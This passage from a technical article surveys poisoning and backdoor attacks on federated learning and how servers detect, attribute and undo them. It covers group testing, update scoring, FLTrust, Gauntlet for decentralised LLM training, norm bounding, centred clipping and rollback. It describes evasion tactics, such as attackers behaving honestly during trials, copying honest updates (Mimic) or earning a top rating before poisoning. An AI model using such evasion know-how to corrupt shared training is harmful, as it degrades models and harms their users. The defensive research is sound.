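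An attacker who sends false updates only in some rounds could produce the same irregular pattern. The server's operator therefore has to consider how common each explanation is. Suppose one training run in ten loses three points of accuracy to an innocent fault and one in 1,000 loses three points to an attack. Only about 1% of the runs that come out three points low were then attacked. The real proportions are unknown, but hardware faults and programming errors are well documented in large runs, while convergence-prevention attacks on deployed systems are not.

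Even a fault that always comes from the same client does not prove an attack, because a defective GPU can look very much like a persistent attacker. Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected came from a lasting defect that recurred on the same GPU. A long fault-free record before the first fault does not prove an attack either, since Zheng and colleagues found that 40% of the defects in their records appeared only about a year after the GPU entered service.

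Whether a bad client is faulty or malicious may not matter much for the current model, because the server should exclude it either way. The difference matters more afterwards, because a company can repair or replace a broken machine, while an attacker may return under another name with updates that are harder to spot.

### Damage to one group of users

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of harm to one group of users, as with the edge-case backdoors. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training examples from one part of the population, such as people who share certain features. The attack also harms members of the group whose data the attacker didn't corrupt. The attacker needs to know very little about the model, and the number of corrupted examples required is proportional to the size of the group, so attacking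 a small group takes few of them.

Vassilev and colleagues class this as targeted poisoning, but it resembles both main types of attack. The model fails on ordinary inputs without needing a trigger, as in convergence prevention, but its results on most of the test set are unaffected, as with a backdoor.

Suppose a group supplies 2% of the test inputs and the model's accuracy for that group falls from 85% to 45%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 points. With 10,000 test inputs, this is about two standard errors, which a server could easily dismiss as chance. If the server scores the group separately, it has only 200 inputs and a standard error of 2.5 points, but the drop is 40 points, or about 16 standard errors.

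The server can do this only if it knows which groups to check. Testing many groups also brings back false alarms. If the server checks 1,000 groups and investigates every score more than two standard errors below the baseline, it will investigate about 23 by chance. A stricter threshold of four standard errors would remove nearly all of these and still easily catch a drop of 40 points.

Each group also needs its own baseline. A model may always have done worse for people who write in a minority language because it had fewer examples to learn from, in which case comparing their results with the average user's would wrongly suggest an attack. It would be fairer to compare the group's results with its own results under an earlier model, provided that model was clean.

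In a federation of hospitals, each hospital can test the shared model on its own patients and report poor results. This helps when the harmed group consists mainly of one hospital's patients, but less when the group is spread thinly across all the hospitals. When the participants are phones, the server may not know who belongs to which group, because the relevant data never leave the device. It could ask phones to report their own accuracy by group, but this would reduce privacy somewhat, and the attacker's phones could send false reports.

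Vassilev and colleagues consider targeted poisoning notoriously difficult to defend against, and they cite an impossibility result for the subpopulation version. They suggest protecting the training data through access controls and records of its origin. A company can do this with a dataset it holds, but a federated server has no such control over its clients' data.

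## Can the server find the clients responsible?

A test score measures the whole shared model, so a low score doesn't show which clients are responsible. To find them, the server can train without some clients and see whether the score recovers, or examine each client's updates. Both methods take more work than noticing the low score, and both can lead the server to exclude honest clients.

### Blocking workers to see what happens

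Baruch and colleagues suggested blocking subsets of the workers and observing the effect on training. This could be hard in a setup like their MNIST experiment, where 12 of the 51 workers were malicious.

Blocking one worker at a time would achieve little. With all 12 bad workers sending values at 1.5σ, the plain average is off by 0.35σ, as calculated earlier, and blocking one of them only reduces this to 11/50 × 1.5σ, or 0.33σ. If the server uses Krum, blocking one may make no difference, because the other 11 still send the same false update. Blocking a large group solves the problem completely only if the group includes all the bad workers. If the server blocks 25 workers at random, the chance of this is about 1 in 30,000.

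It is easier to look for a small group with no bad workers. The server trains with only that group for a while and checks whether the model does better. The chance that a random group of five is clean is

(39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (51 × 50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 0.25

so the server would need about four trials on average to find one. For a group of ten the chance is about 5%, and the server would need about 20 trials. It should compare groups of the same size, because five workers have only a tenth of the data and may do worse than 51 honest ones in any case. Once it has a clean group, it can add the other 46 workers one at a time and see which of them spoil the result. That makes about 50 trials, and each must last long enough for the damage to show in the test score.

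A data centre operator can use a quicker method and recompute a suspect's update on another machine, as it would to check for faulty hardware. Banks and hospitals would not share their data for this, but they can take part in every round, so the server can still run the trials. The trials are impractical with phones, which rarely take part twice.

Bad workers could also behave well during a trial. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who decide in each round whether to send a false update or an honest one. A group with one such attacker will look clean in any round when the attacker sends an honest update.

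### Testing overlapping groups

Medical laboratories have a similar problem when they screen many people for a rare infection. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed testing pooled samples, so that one negative result clears everybody in the pool. If the pools overlap, the pattern of results can also identify who is infected. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If only the first group does badly, client 2 is cleared by its membership in the second, and client 1, client 4 or both must be responsible.

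Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, apply this to federated learning. In their main experiments, they put 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four, so that each client belongs to about two groups. The test takes one round:

1. Every client trains as usual, and the server obtains the combined update of each group.
2. The server tests the eight resulting models on 100 examples of its own. It also summarises part of each model's last layer in one number, chosen to bring out the differences between groups.
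3. It sorts the groups into clusters using the test result and this number. It treats the cluster with the best average result as clean and all other groups as contaminated.
4. It works out how likely each client is to be malicious, assuming that any group's result has a 5% chance of being wrong. It then excludes the likeliest culprits from the rest of the training.

All the groups reuse the same updates, so no client has to train more than once. The main overhead is communication, which roughly doubles for that round.

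Xhemrishi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing whom to exclude. The server either estimates the number of malicious clients and excludes that many, or excludes every client whose probability of being malicious passes a threshold. In the experiments below, the malicious clients had shifted every label in their data to the next class, and the server ran the test once, in round 5. The skin images are photographs of moles, melanomas and other lesions, and the table gives the average accuracy across classes for them.

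| Data and number of malicious clients | No defence | Exclude the estimated number | Exclude by threshold | Exclude exactly the right clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, none | 81.7% | 81.4% | 80.5% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR10, 3 of 15 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR10, 5 of 15 | 49.1% | 71.7% | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Skin images, 3 of 15 | 54.0% | 61.5% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Skin images, 5 of 15 | 42.6% | 55.5% | 50.1% | 58.9% |

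With three malicious clients, excluding as many clients as were estimated to be malicious recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Five malicious clients are harder to find because few groups are free of them, and if every group tests as contaminated, FedGT flags all 15 clients as malicious.

A model can be accurate even if the server misidentifies some of the malicious clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues also simulated the last step for the threshold method. The method made no mistakes with one malicious client, but their figures imply that it misjudged about two of the 15 clients when three were malicious, and four or five when five were. The CIFAR10 clients all had similar data, so the server could exclude a few honest ones without losing much accuracy. The server may not need to identify anyone to get a good model. With five malicious clients, an aggregation rule related to the median reached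 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR10 without excluding any client.

The main advantage of group testing is that it works with secure aggregation. A server that sees only the sum of all 15 updates cannot tell the clients apart, while one that sees each update separately can test every client but may also be able to reconstruct some of their private data. In FedGT, the server sees only sums over small groups. The groups need careful design, because a server could subtract the sum for clients 1, 2 and 3 from the sum for clients 1, 2, 3 and 4 to obtain client 4's update. With the groups that Xhemrishi and colleagues chose, every such combination still mixes the updates of at least four clients, compared with 15 when the server sees only the full sum.

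Another experiment used 30 clients, six of them malicious, in 12 groups of six. The threshold method again came close to excluding exactly the malicious clients. These numbers are realistic for a group of hospitals or banks but far smaller than those in training across phones.

### Scoring each update on held-out data

Without secure aggregation, the server can measure what each update does to the model. Fang, Cao and colleagues, in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), proposed two ways of doing this. For each client, the server computes the new shared model once with the client's update and once without it. It then compares the two models on a validation set, which is a small set of examples that it holds back from training:

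score = error rate with the client − error rate without the client

In error-based rejection, the server discards the updates with the highest scores and combines the rest. Loss-based rejection is the same except that it compares the loss.

Fang and colleagues tested both on a simple MNIST classifier with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a validation set of 100 images. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

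| Aggregation rule | No attack | Attack | Attack, error-based rejection | Attack, loss-based rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |

Loss-based rejection completely undid the attack under the trimmed mean and the median. The loss probably works better than the error rate because it is a finer measure. On 100 images, the error rate can only change in steps of one percentage point, so leaving out one client in 100 will often not change it. The loss also changes with small shifts in the model's confidence.

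Neither method protected Krum, probably because Krum adopts a single update. Leaving out a client that Krum did not select usually leaves the model unchanged, and leaving out the false update it did select does not help if Krum then selects a near copy from another attacker. All the clients then have scores close to zero, so the server has little evidence of which ones are responsible.

Both methods require the server to assume a maximum number of malicious clients and discard that many updates in every round. Some of the discarded updates will often come from honest clients. Fang and colleagues say this is why the error rate sometimes rose, as it did when they combined the median with error-based rejection.

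The server can avoid the problem of copies by scoring each update on its own. In *Zeno* (2018) the score is, in the notation used earlier,

score = L(θ) − L(θ + η · u) − ρ|u|²

where L is the loss on a small random sample of data, and ρ sets a penalty for long updates. The server averages the updates with the highest scores. Take the example in which four honest clients sent values near 1 and the fifth sent −50, and suppose that the parameter is now 0, its best value is 1 and the loss is the squared distance from 1. With η = 1 and no penalty, the honest updates score 0.99 or 1, and the false one scores −2,600. Copies of the false update would all score −2,600 too, so this can work even if most clients are malicious, provided the server discards enough updates.

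A subtle attack is harder to catch this way because an honest update with a small bias added may still lower the loss in that round. The bias would reduce the update's score slightly, but honest scores vary too.

A server that tests clients individually might also catch an attacker who has done no visible damage. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, trained a detector of network intrusions with three clients. Each contributed 100 decision trees, and the shared model took a majority vote of all 300. One client reversed the labels on part of its data. The shared model's accuracy never moved by more than 0.02 percentage points, because the honest trees outvoted the others, but the attacker's own trees did worse on a shared test set:

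| Share of labels reversed | Accuracy of the attacker's own trees |
|---|---|
| None | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 84.33% |

This was a single simulation, and the last figure is surprisingly high. With only two classes, a model that accurately learned from data with 60% of the labels reversed should be wrong more often than right. Still, the shared model's score can look normal when one client's score does not.

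### Comparing updates with a trusted one

A server with some data of its own can also train on it and use the resulting update as a reference. *FLTrust* (2020) does this with a small, clean "root dataset" that the server collects itself. In each round the server computes its own update u₀ and gives client k the weight

wₖ = max(0, cos(uₖ, u₀))

where the cosine is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A reversed update gets no weight, and neither does any other update more than 90 degrees from the server's. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average, so clients gain nothing by sending long updates.

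The server can also use these weights as evidence about the clients, by looking for those whose weight stays near zero. In experiments on six datasets, with a large share of the clients malicious and attacks tailored to the defence, FLTrust produced models as good as those trained by plain averaging without an attack. But Xie, Fang and Gong later reported that their PoisonedFL attack broke FLTrust and other defences.

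FLTrust also depends on the root dataset being similar to the clients' data. If an honest client has many examples of something that the root dataset lacks, its update may point in a different direction from the server's and receive a low weight.

### Scoring strangers on open networks

Open networks particularly need attribution, because anyone can join and the network pays peers for useful updates. Lidin and colleagues built a scoring system called Gauntlet for the 1.2-billion-parameter language model described earlier. A participant called a validator judges updates in place of the server. As in Zeno, the validator measures the loss on a random sample of data before and after applying a peer's update. It uses a smaller step than in training, because single updates are noisy and a full step often raised the loss and made the rankings inconsistent.

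Raw scores varied a lot from round to round, even for a peer that did nothing different, but the ranking of peers within a round was more consistent. Gauntlet therefore bases its ratings on rankings. In each round, the validator picks five peers at random, ranks them by how much they lowered the loss, and adjusts their ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games.

A peer can get a good rating without doing any training, by copying another peer's update. To detect this, the validator assigns each peer its own portion of the data in every round. An update should lower the loss more on the data used to compute it than on other data. The validator records +1 if the peer's update did better on its assigned data than on random data and −1 if it did worse, and keeps a running average. An honest peer's average should rise above zero, while a copier's should stay near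 zero. The peer's overall score is its rating multiplied by this average, so a copier gets a low score even if the copied update is good.

The validator also runs checks that need little computation on a larger number of peers. It looks for updates that are late, missing or in the wrong format, and for peers whose copy of the model has drifted from the validator's. Each failure cuts the peer's running average by a quarter, so five in a row reduce it to 24% of its earlier value. Only the 15 peers with the highest scores contribute to the shared model.

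Lidin and colleagues tested the ratings in a simulation with three peers. One trained on twice as much data as the others, and another paused for three rounds and carried on with an outdated model. The ratings soon separated all three. On three standard tests, the model from the live run scored between 0.5 points below and 0.3 points above a conventionally trained one. Neither result shows how many malicious peers Gauntlet would catch, because the simulation contained no attackers and nobody knows how many there were in the live run. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a peer could still behave maliciously in ways the scores do not detect.

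A later run with Gauntlet trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 different peers contributed. In an average round, 24.4 peers submitted updates and the system used 16.9 of them, leaving out nearly a third. It accepted at most 20 per round, and it also rejected updates that failed a check, were of poor quality or were suspected of being copied. The figures do not show how many of the rejected peers were dishonest.

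The model beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text, on two of seven tests and trailed it by 0.6 to 5.4 points on the other five. Strangers can evidently train a large model together under this system. It is less clear how much the scoring contributed, because there was no comparable run without it.

### Comparing a client with its own past

An honest client trains on the same data each time it takes part, so if the shared model has changed only a little since the last round, the client's next update should be fairly predictable. FLDetector, a method from 2022, uses this predictability to look for attackers. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server predicts each client's model from earlier ones and flags clients whose models differ greatly from the predictions over several rounds. Unlike the methods that score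 updates on held-out data, FLDetector does not require the server to have any data of its own.

FLDetector could catch an attacker who invents a new false update in each round. However, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributes this to the clients' heterogeneous data.

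PoisonedFL defeats the method more directly. Its clients never change direction, so their earlier updates predict their later ones well. Xie, Fang and Gong point out that FLDetector is built on the assumption that honest clients are consistent in exactly this way. Flagging clients that are too consistent would not help much, since attackers can also evade that kind of detector, as described earlier.

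### How an update responds to compression

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which introduces small errors. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these errors, which most researchers treat as a nuisance, as a clue to which clients are malicious. Two updates can be roughly the same distance from the average and still compress differently, much as a photograph of a clear sky makes a smaller file than one of gravel.

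Their method, CRAFT, has the server compress and decompress every update itself, since a malicious client could lie about the results. It records five measurements for each update:

- the size of the error relative to the update
- the mean squared error
- how far the update's direction changes
- how the share of values near zero changes
- how much smaller the file becomes

Honest updates should have similar measurements. The server finds the majority group, gives clients less weight the further their measurements are from that group, and takes a weighted median of the updates.

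Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with 25 clients, nine of them malicious, on three datasets and six attacks, including "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation. CRAFT produced the most accurate model of the seven methods they compared in 7 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the other 11. Its main advantage may be consistency, which matters because a server does not know in advance which attack it will face.

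These are accuracies of the shared model, so they do not directly measure how well CRAFT identifies attackers. The clients also had similar data. If their data differed more, honest updates might vary enough in how they compress to hide false ones. Shome and Eiers argue that an attack too weak to change the measurements is unlikely to do much damage. However, a small bias can add up over many rounds.

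### Which tests would miss a backdoor?

Any method that checks only for lower accuracy or higher loss on ordinary data can miss a backdoor, for the same reason that a routine test of the shared model can. This applies to blocking workers, to both of Fang and colleagues' methods and to Zeno. It also applies to FedGT if the server scores the groups by overall accuracy. Gauntlet might pay the attacker, since an update that plants a backdoor can also improve the model's predictions on ordinary text. If the attacker also trained on the assigned data, the update would pass the check for copying too.

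A more specific test helps only if it measures what the attack changes. Xhemrishi and colleagues also tried an attack in which malicious clients relabelled horses as deer in CIFAR10. With five malicious clients and no defence, the model mistook 38.4% of horses for deer, yet its overall accuracy was only 2.4 points lower than with no malicious clients. When the server scored each group on how many horses it recognised, the threshold method reduced these mistakes to 5.3%, about as low as when the server excluded exactly the malicious clients. A server could routinely check every class this way, but it would still miss a backdoor that affects only horses with a certain mark, unless its test images included the mark.

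FLTrust, FLDetector and CRAFT examine the updates themselves, so leaving accuracy unchanged is not enough to hide a backdoor from them. They might still miss a backdoor whose update looks ordinary, and Shome and Eiers did not test CRAFT against backdoors.

If someone discovers a backdoor after the model is deployed, the server has an input that reveals it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes FLForensics, a method that starts from such an input and traces the clients responsible. It correctly classified all or nearly all clients as malicious or honest in every experiment, and on CIFAR10 it never flagged an honest one. A simpler version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged over 10% of the honest clients, because some of them looked just like attackers on that input. The method requires the server to store earlier versions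 of the model, and the backdoor may already have done harm by the time tracing begins.

### Blaming honest clients

When attackers are rare, even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest clients. Suppose 100 of a million phones are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest phones. It will flag 99 malicious phones and about 10,000 honest ones. If three of 15 hospitals were malicious, the same detector would usually flag only those three.

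Real detectors probably make more mistakes than this, and they are likely to wrongly flag clients with unusual data. Xhemrishi and colleagues ran experiments with skin images from several camera systems, in which two clients had data very unlike the rest. FedGT sometimes flagged honest clients there because their updates made the model worse on the test images. The model sometimes did better without these clients than when the server excluded only the malicious ones. But the threshold method excluded too many clients. With four malicious clients, it ended at 53.3%, compared with 61.3% when the server excluded exactly the right ones. An excluded hospital may also be the only one with examples of a rare disease, and the loss would barely affect results on a test set with few such examples.

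Two recent proposals try to learn how much honest updates vary before judging anyone:

- Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, have the server observe some early rounds and fit a bell curve to how similar the updates are in direction. Later it rejects updates that do not fit. They report that this raised accuracy on the class under attack by 43% to 65%, but the method assumes that nobody attacks during the early rounds.
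- EnCAgg needs at least two clients that the server knows to be honest. The distance between their updates tells the server how close together honest updates should be. It then generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest group, so that honest clients a little further out are not cut off from it.

Attackers who know about the early rounds in GShield could wait until those rounds are over before attacking. EnCAgg avoids this problem, but it relies on known honest clients, and someone has to vouch for them. That is easier when the clients are hospitals than when they are phones.

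*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Mimic, in which malicious clients copy the update of one honest client. Each copy is a good update on its own, but together they give that client's data too much influence. A server that notices the copies cannot tell from the updates alone which client computed the original. If it flags everyone who sent the same update, it also penalizes the honest client. Gauntlet's assigned data could identify that client, but only because the validator has access to the training data, which a federated server lacks.

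### What a ban achieves

Even when the server identifies the right clients, excluding them helps less if they can easily return. A bank cannot easily rejoin a federation under another name. Bans are much less effective against phones, because the server may not recognise a banned phone, and an attacker who simulates phones can create more.

On an open network, a banned peer can register again, but under Gauntlet it starts with a score of zero and must displace one of the 15 best peers before its updates count. Lidin and colleagues expected each peer training the 72-billion-parameter model to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so earning a place honestly was expensive. This makes large numbers of fake identities much less useful to an attacker than they would be in a federation of phones.

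An attacker with the resources to train honestly could do so until it is among the top 15 and then start sending false updates. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator measured the effect of only five randomly chosen peers per round, so it measured each of the top 15 in at most one round in three on average. The attacker could therefore contribute several false updates before its rating fell far enough for it to be removed.

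## How can the server limit or undo the damage?

A server can protect the model without identifying malicious clients. It can use a robust aggregation rule, limit how far any one client can move the model, or compare updates with those from earlier rounds. If these measures fail, it can try to repair the model afterwards, but it then usually needs to identify the clients to exclude.

### What a convergence guarantee promises

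Many robust aggregation rules come with a proof that training converges despite a certain number of bad clients. These proofs typically show that the gradient of the error becomes small, so small changes to the parameters no longer improve the model much, but the model may still be inaccurate.

A neural network's error has many low points, some much worse than others, like valleys of different depths separated by ridges. If attackers push the model out of a deep valley into a shallower one, honest updates will then take it to the bottom of the shallower valley, so training still converges, as the proof guarantees, but to a poor model.

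A server can't rely on honest clients to repair the model once an attack has ended. In an MNIST experiment in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, malicious workers attacked for 50 epochs (the paper's unit of training time) and then stopped. Under Krum, and under a median-related rule called GeoMed, the model was still ineffective at least 950 epochs later. Attackers can do this much damage by concentrating a false update on a single parameter, the weakness that Bulyan was designed to remedy.

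Some methods guarantee accuracy directly. Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL against one of them, FLCert, which trains several models on different subsets of the clients and takes a majority vote. If the subsets do not overlap, three malicious clients can corrupt at most three models. Any input on which the correct answer leads by more than six votes is then still classified correctly, whatever those clients send. But the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero when a moderate number of clients are malicious. Each model also learns from fewer clients. When Shejwalkar and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR10 with no attack, a similar certified ensemble reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

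### Limiting what one client can do

Norm bounding is a much cheaper defence. The server sets a maximum length τ, shortens any update that exceeds it, and averages the results. An update u becomes

u · min(1, τ/|u|)

In the earlier example, four honest clients sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth sent −50. With τ = 2, the server shortens −50 to −2 and leaves the other values unchanged. The average is (4.0 − 2) / 5 = 0.4, compared with −9.2 under plain averaging. The step now points in the right direction but is less than half as long as the honest average of 1.0.

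The limit τ has to fall as training proceeds. If the honest updates have shrunk to 0.1 each and τ is still 2, the average is (0.4 − 2) / 5 = −0.32, and the attacker again determines its direction. Norm bounding protects best when few clients are malicious. One malicious phone in a round of 50 can contribute at most τ/50 to the average.

A server can also limit how much data each client trains on. This helps against data poisoning because a client with more mislabelled examples produces a larger and more harmful update. The average FEMNIST client in Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments had about 20 examples, but they gave each malicious client up to 20,000 to make the attack as strong as possible. They consider 100 times the average a realistic maximum because a phone can process only a limited amount of data in one round. Below that limit, data poisoning had a negligible effect under robust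 aggregation rules. They describe its effect under plain averaging inconsistently, as negligible in one passage and "non-trivial" for some datasets in another.

The server cannot count a phone's examples, so the training program on the phone would have to enforce the limit. That works against an attacker who can only tamper with the data, but not against one who has broken into the program.

### Using what earlier rounds reveal

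The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all use only the current round's updates. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that no rule of this kind can fully withstand an attack that builds up over many rounds. A simple example shows why. Suppose that in each round about ten of 100 workers send the value 10 and the others send 0. There are two possible explanations:

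- All the workers are honest, and each has a 10% chance per round of drawing unusual examples and sending 10. The right average is 1.
- Ten workers are malicious and send 10 every time. The right average is 0.

The two cases look the same within a single round, so a rule without memory gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in at least one. The proof shows that, on some problems, an error at least proportional to ασ² remains however long training runs, where α is the fraction of bad workers and σ² is the variance of honest gradients.

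A server can tell the cases apart if it has information about what each worker sent in the past. With momentum, each worker sends a running average of its gradients. All 100 averages will settle around 1 if everyone is honest, but if ten workers are malicious, their averages will be close to 10 while the other ninety stay at 0.

*Learning from History* combines momentum with a rule called centred clipping. This resembles norm bounding, but the server limits each update's distance from the previous round's result, v, instead of its length:

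v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (uₖ − v) · min(1, τ/|uₖ − v|)

With the same five updates, v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the honest updates are all within 0.1 of v, so they count in full, while the server treats the −50 as 0.5 below v. The new result is 0.9, much closer to the honest average than the 0.4 from norm bounding. The server can use a tight limit because honest updates, once averaged over time, stay close to the previous result.

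Momentum and a suitable aggregation rule together bring the gradient as close to zero as desired if the workers have similar data and training runs for enough rounds. For centred clipping, the proof applies only when at most 10% of workers are bad, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000, so the proof gives little information about how accurate a real model will be.

The method worked well in tests with more malicious workers than the proof allows. The CIFAR10 tests used 25 workers, of which five were malicious in most attacks and 11 in inner-product manipulation. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping gave the best results in almost all the experiments. Against "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation, its results came very close to those of training without attackers.

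These results assume that the same workers are bad throughout. If attackers could control a different group in each round, the impossibility proof would apply to every method, including those with memory. The server can keep a record of each worker when the workers are machines in a data centre or hospitals with known identities. But a phone that takes part once has no earlier gradients to average, and an attacker who returns under a new name starts a new record.

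### The error that remains when clients differ

Remembering clients' past updates does not help the server if some honest clients consistently differ from the rest. Suppose the ten clients that send 10 in every round are hospitals with unusual patients. Their record looks exactly like that of ten attackers. The right average is 1 if they are honest and 0 if they are malicious. The server's safest choice is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way.

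Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that no training method can avoid this problem in general. They also showed how close a good method can get. Leaving out constants, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is at most of the order of

αζ² + σ√((α + 1/n)/T) + 1/T

where ζ measures how much the honest clients' true gradients differ from one another, and σ measures the noise within each client's gradient. The last two terms shrink as training continues. The first is an error floor that remains however long training lasts. It is proportional to the fraction of bad clients, so halving that fraction halves the floor.

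This is worse than Yin and colleagues' result for clients with similar data, where the harm from bad clients shrinks as each client contributes more examples. With heterogeneous data, more examples don't remove the differences between clients, so some of the harm remains.

Many aggregation rules do worse than the floor requires because they ignore unusual honest clients even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues address this with bucketing. The server randomly groups the updates, usually in pairs, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. Pairing halves the variance, so unusual clients are less likely to lose their influence. But each bad client can also spoil its partner's contribution. With five bad clients out of 25, up to five of the 13 groups may be bad, or 38% instead of 20%.

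The table shows accuracy on MNIST when clients hold different digits. The runs without an attack had 20 clients, and some digits were much rarer than others. In the other runs, five of 25 clients carried out the Mimic attack described earlier, copying one honest client.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, with bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
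| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped Krum and the median considerably, but both still did much worse than averaging under Mimic. Averaging does well here only because the attackers copy ordinary updates, and a single huge update would still ruin it. Centred clipping does nearly as well without that weakness, but it requires choosing τ.

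The floor disappears if one model can fit every honest client's data. Each honest client's gradient is then zero at the best parameters, so honest updates become more alike as training proceeds and false ones stand out more. The proof also requires the fraction of bad clients to be small, and the limit is lower when honest clients disagree more. Karimireddy and colleagues think most realistic models are large enough to fit every honest client's data. That may be too optimistic for tasks such as predicting the next word, because people finish the same sentence in different ways and no model can be right for all of them.

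### Do simple defences suffice at production scale?

These proofs deal with the worst case, while Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to simulate a real network of phones. They divided FEMNIST among 34,000 simulated clients and picked 50 of them in each of 500 rounds. Plain averaging lost two points of accuracy when 0.1% of the clients poisoned their data, and ten points when 0.01% sent false updates.

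Those figures, from the paper's introduction, conflict with its results section, which gives a baseline of 82.3% and losses of about five points for poisoned data and two for false updates. It is therefore unclear which attack did more damage.

Averaging held up mainly because malicious clients rarely took part. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a round of 50 clients includes one about 0.5% of the time, or in two or three rounds out of 500. That client can send an enormous update, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the model then stops learning altogether. But they report the best accuracy from any round, which assumes that the server saves the best version of the model. Some of averaging's apparent robustness therefore comes from saving earlier models.

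Averaging would do worse with more phones per round. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives a range of 50 to 5,000. With 5,000, about 39% of rounds would include a malicious phone, so the model would probably be ruined within the first few rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that picking more clients per round made false updates more harmful under averaging, though not under the other rules.

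Norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean held up much better, usually losing less than one point even when 1% of the clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues also trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, to see whether slow poisoning would eventually succeed. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than five points.

They conclude that norm bounding is enough for production systems. It also takes far less computation than Multi-Krum, which would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round of 5,000 clients.

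Xie and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, describing federated learning as "considerably less robust than previously thought". PoisonedFL, the attack that always pushes in the same direction, raised the error rate under every defence they tried, including norm bounding. But one in six of their clients was fake. Under norm bounding, clients that make up 1% of a round can shift the average by at most 0.01τ, compared with 0.17τ for one in six, and PoisonedFL repeats the push every round.

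The dispute therefore depends largely on whether fake clients are cheap, as discussed earlier. An attacker who wanted to control one in six clients in a network with a million genuine phones would have to add 200,000 clients, which would cost $5 million with real phones but perhaps very little with simulated ones. Checking that clients are genuine may help an operator that currently accepts any device more than a better aggregation rule would.

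The disagreement may also be partly due to differences in attack strength. Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments predate PoisonedFL, so they do not show how it would perform if only 0.1% of clients were malicious.

### Returning to an earlier version

If an attack has already damaged the model, the server can go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from an earlier round. Checkpoints take up little space compared with a record of every client's updates. Before resuming training, the server should also exclude the clients responsible or, if it can't identify them, switch to a more robust aggregation rule. Otherwise the same attack will damage the model again.

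Rollback suits convergence-prevention attacks because the server can tell from the accuracy record roughly when the damage began and which checkpoints are worth keeping. These attacks harm the model by lowering its accuracy, so a checkpoint that scores well has not suffered much harm. A checkpoint with a backdoor can still score well, so the server may not know how far back to go.

A slow attack makes it harder to see when accuracy began to fall, but the server can estimate this as the last round in which the running total described earlier was zero. In the example where accuracy dropped by 0.05 points per round, the total started growing in round 5 and set off the alarm in round 13. If the server returns to round 4, it loses nine rounds of work and cuts the accuracy loss from 0.65 points to 0.2. Going back a few rounds further would remove the rest.

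If the attack began in the first round, the server has no clean checkpoint to return to. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server may not know when an attack started, and that detection methods often need many updates to identify malicious clients. By then the attackers may have influenced most of the training.

Alternatively, the server can exclude the malicious clients and train a new model from scratch. This removes their influence completely if the server has found them all, but the remaining clients must repeat the entire training run, which may be impractical for phones and other small devices.

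### Rebuilding the model from stored updates

A server that has stored every update can't reliably avoid this work by simply replaying the training without the malicious clients' updates, because the honest clients computed theirs for the poisoned model. Suppose a client's error is (w − 1)², where w is the model's only parameter, so its gradient is 2(w − 1). During the attack w was 3, and the client sent a gradient of 4. At the same point in the replay w is 2, so the correct gradient is 2, and using the stored 4 would move the model too far. When Cao and colleagues tried this simple replay, the resulting models did little better than random guessing.

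FedRecover adjusts each stored gradient for the difference between the two models:

new gradient ≈ old gradient + H × (new parameters − old parameters)

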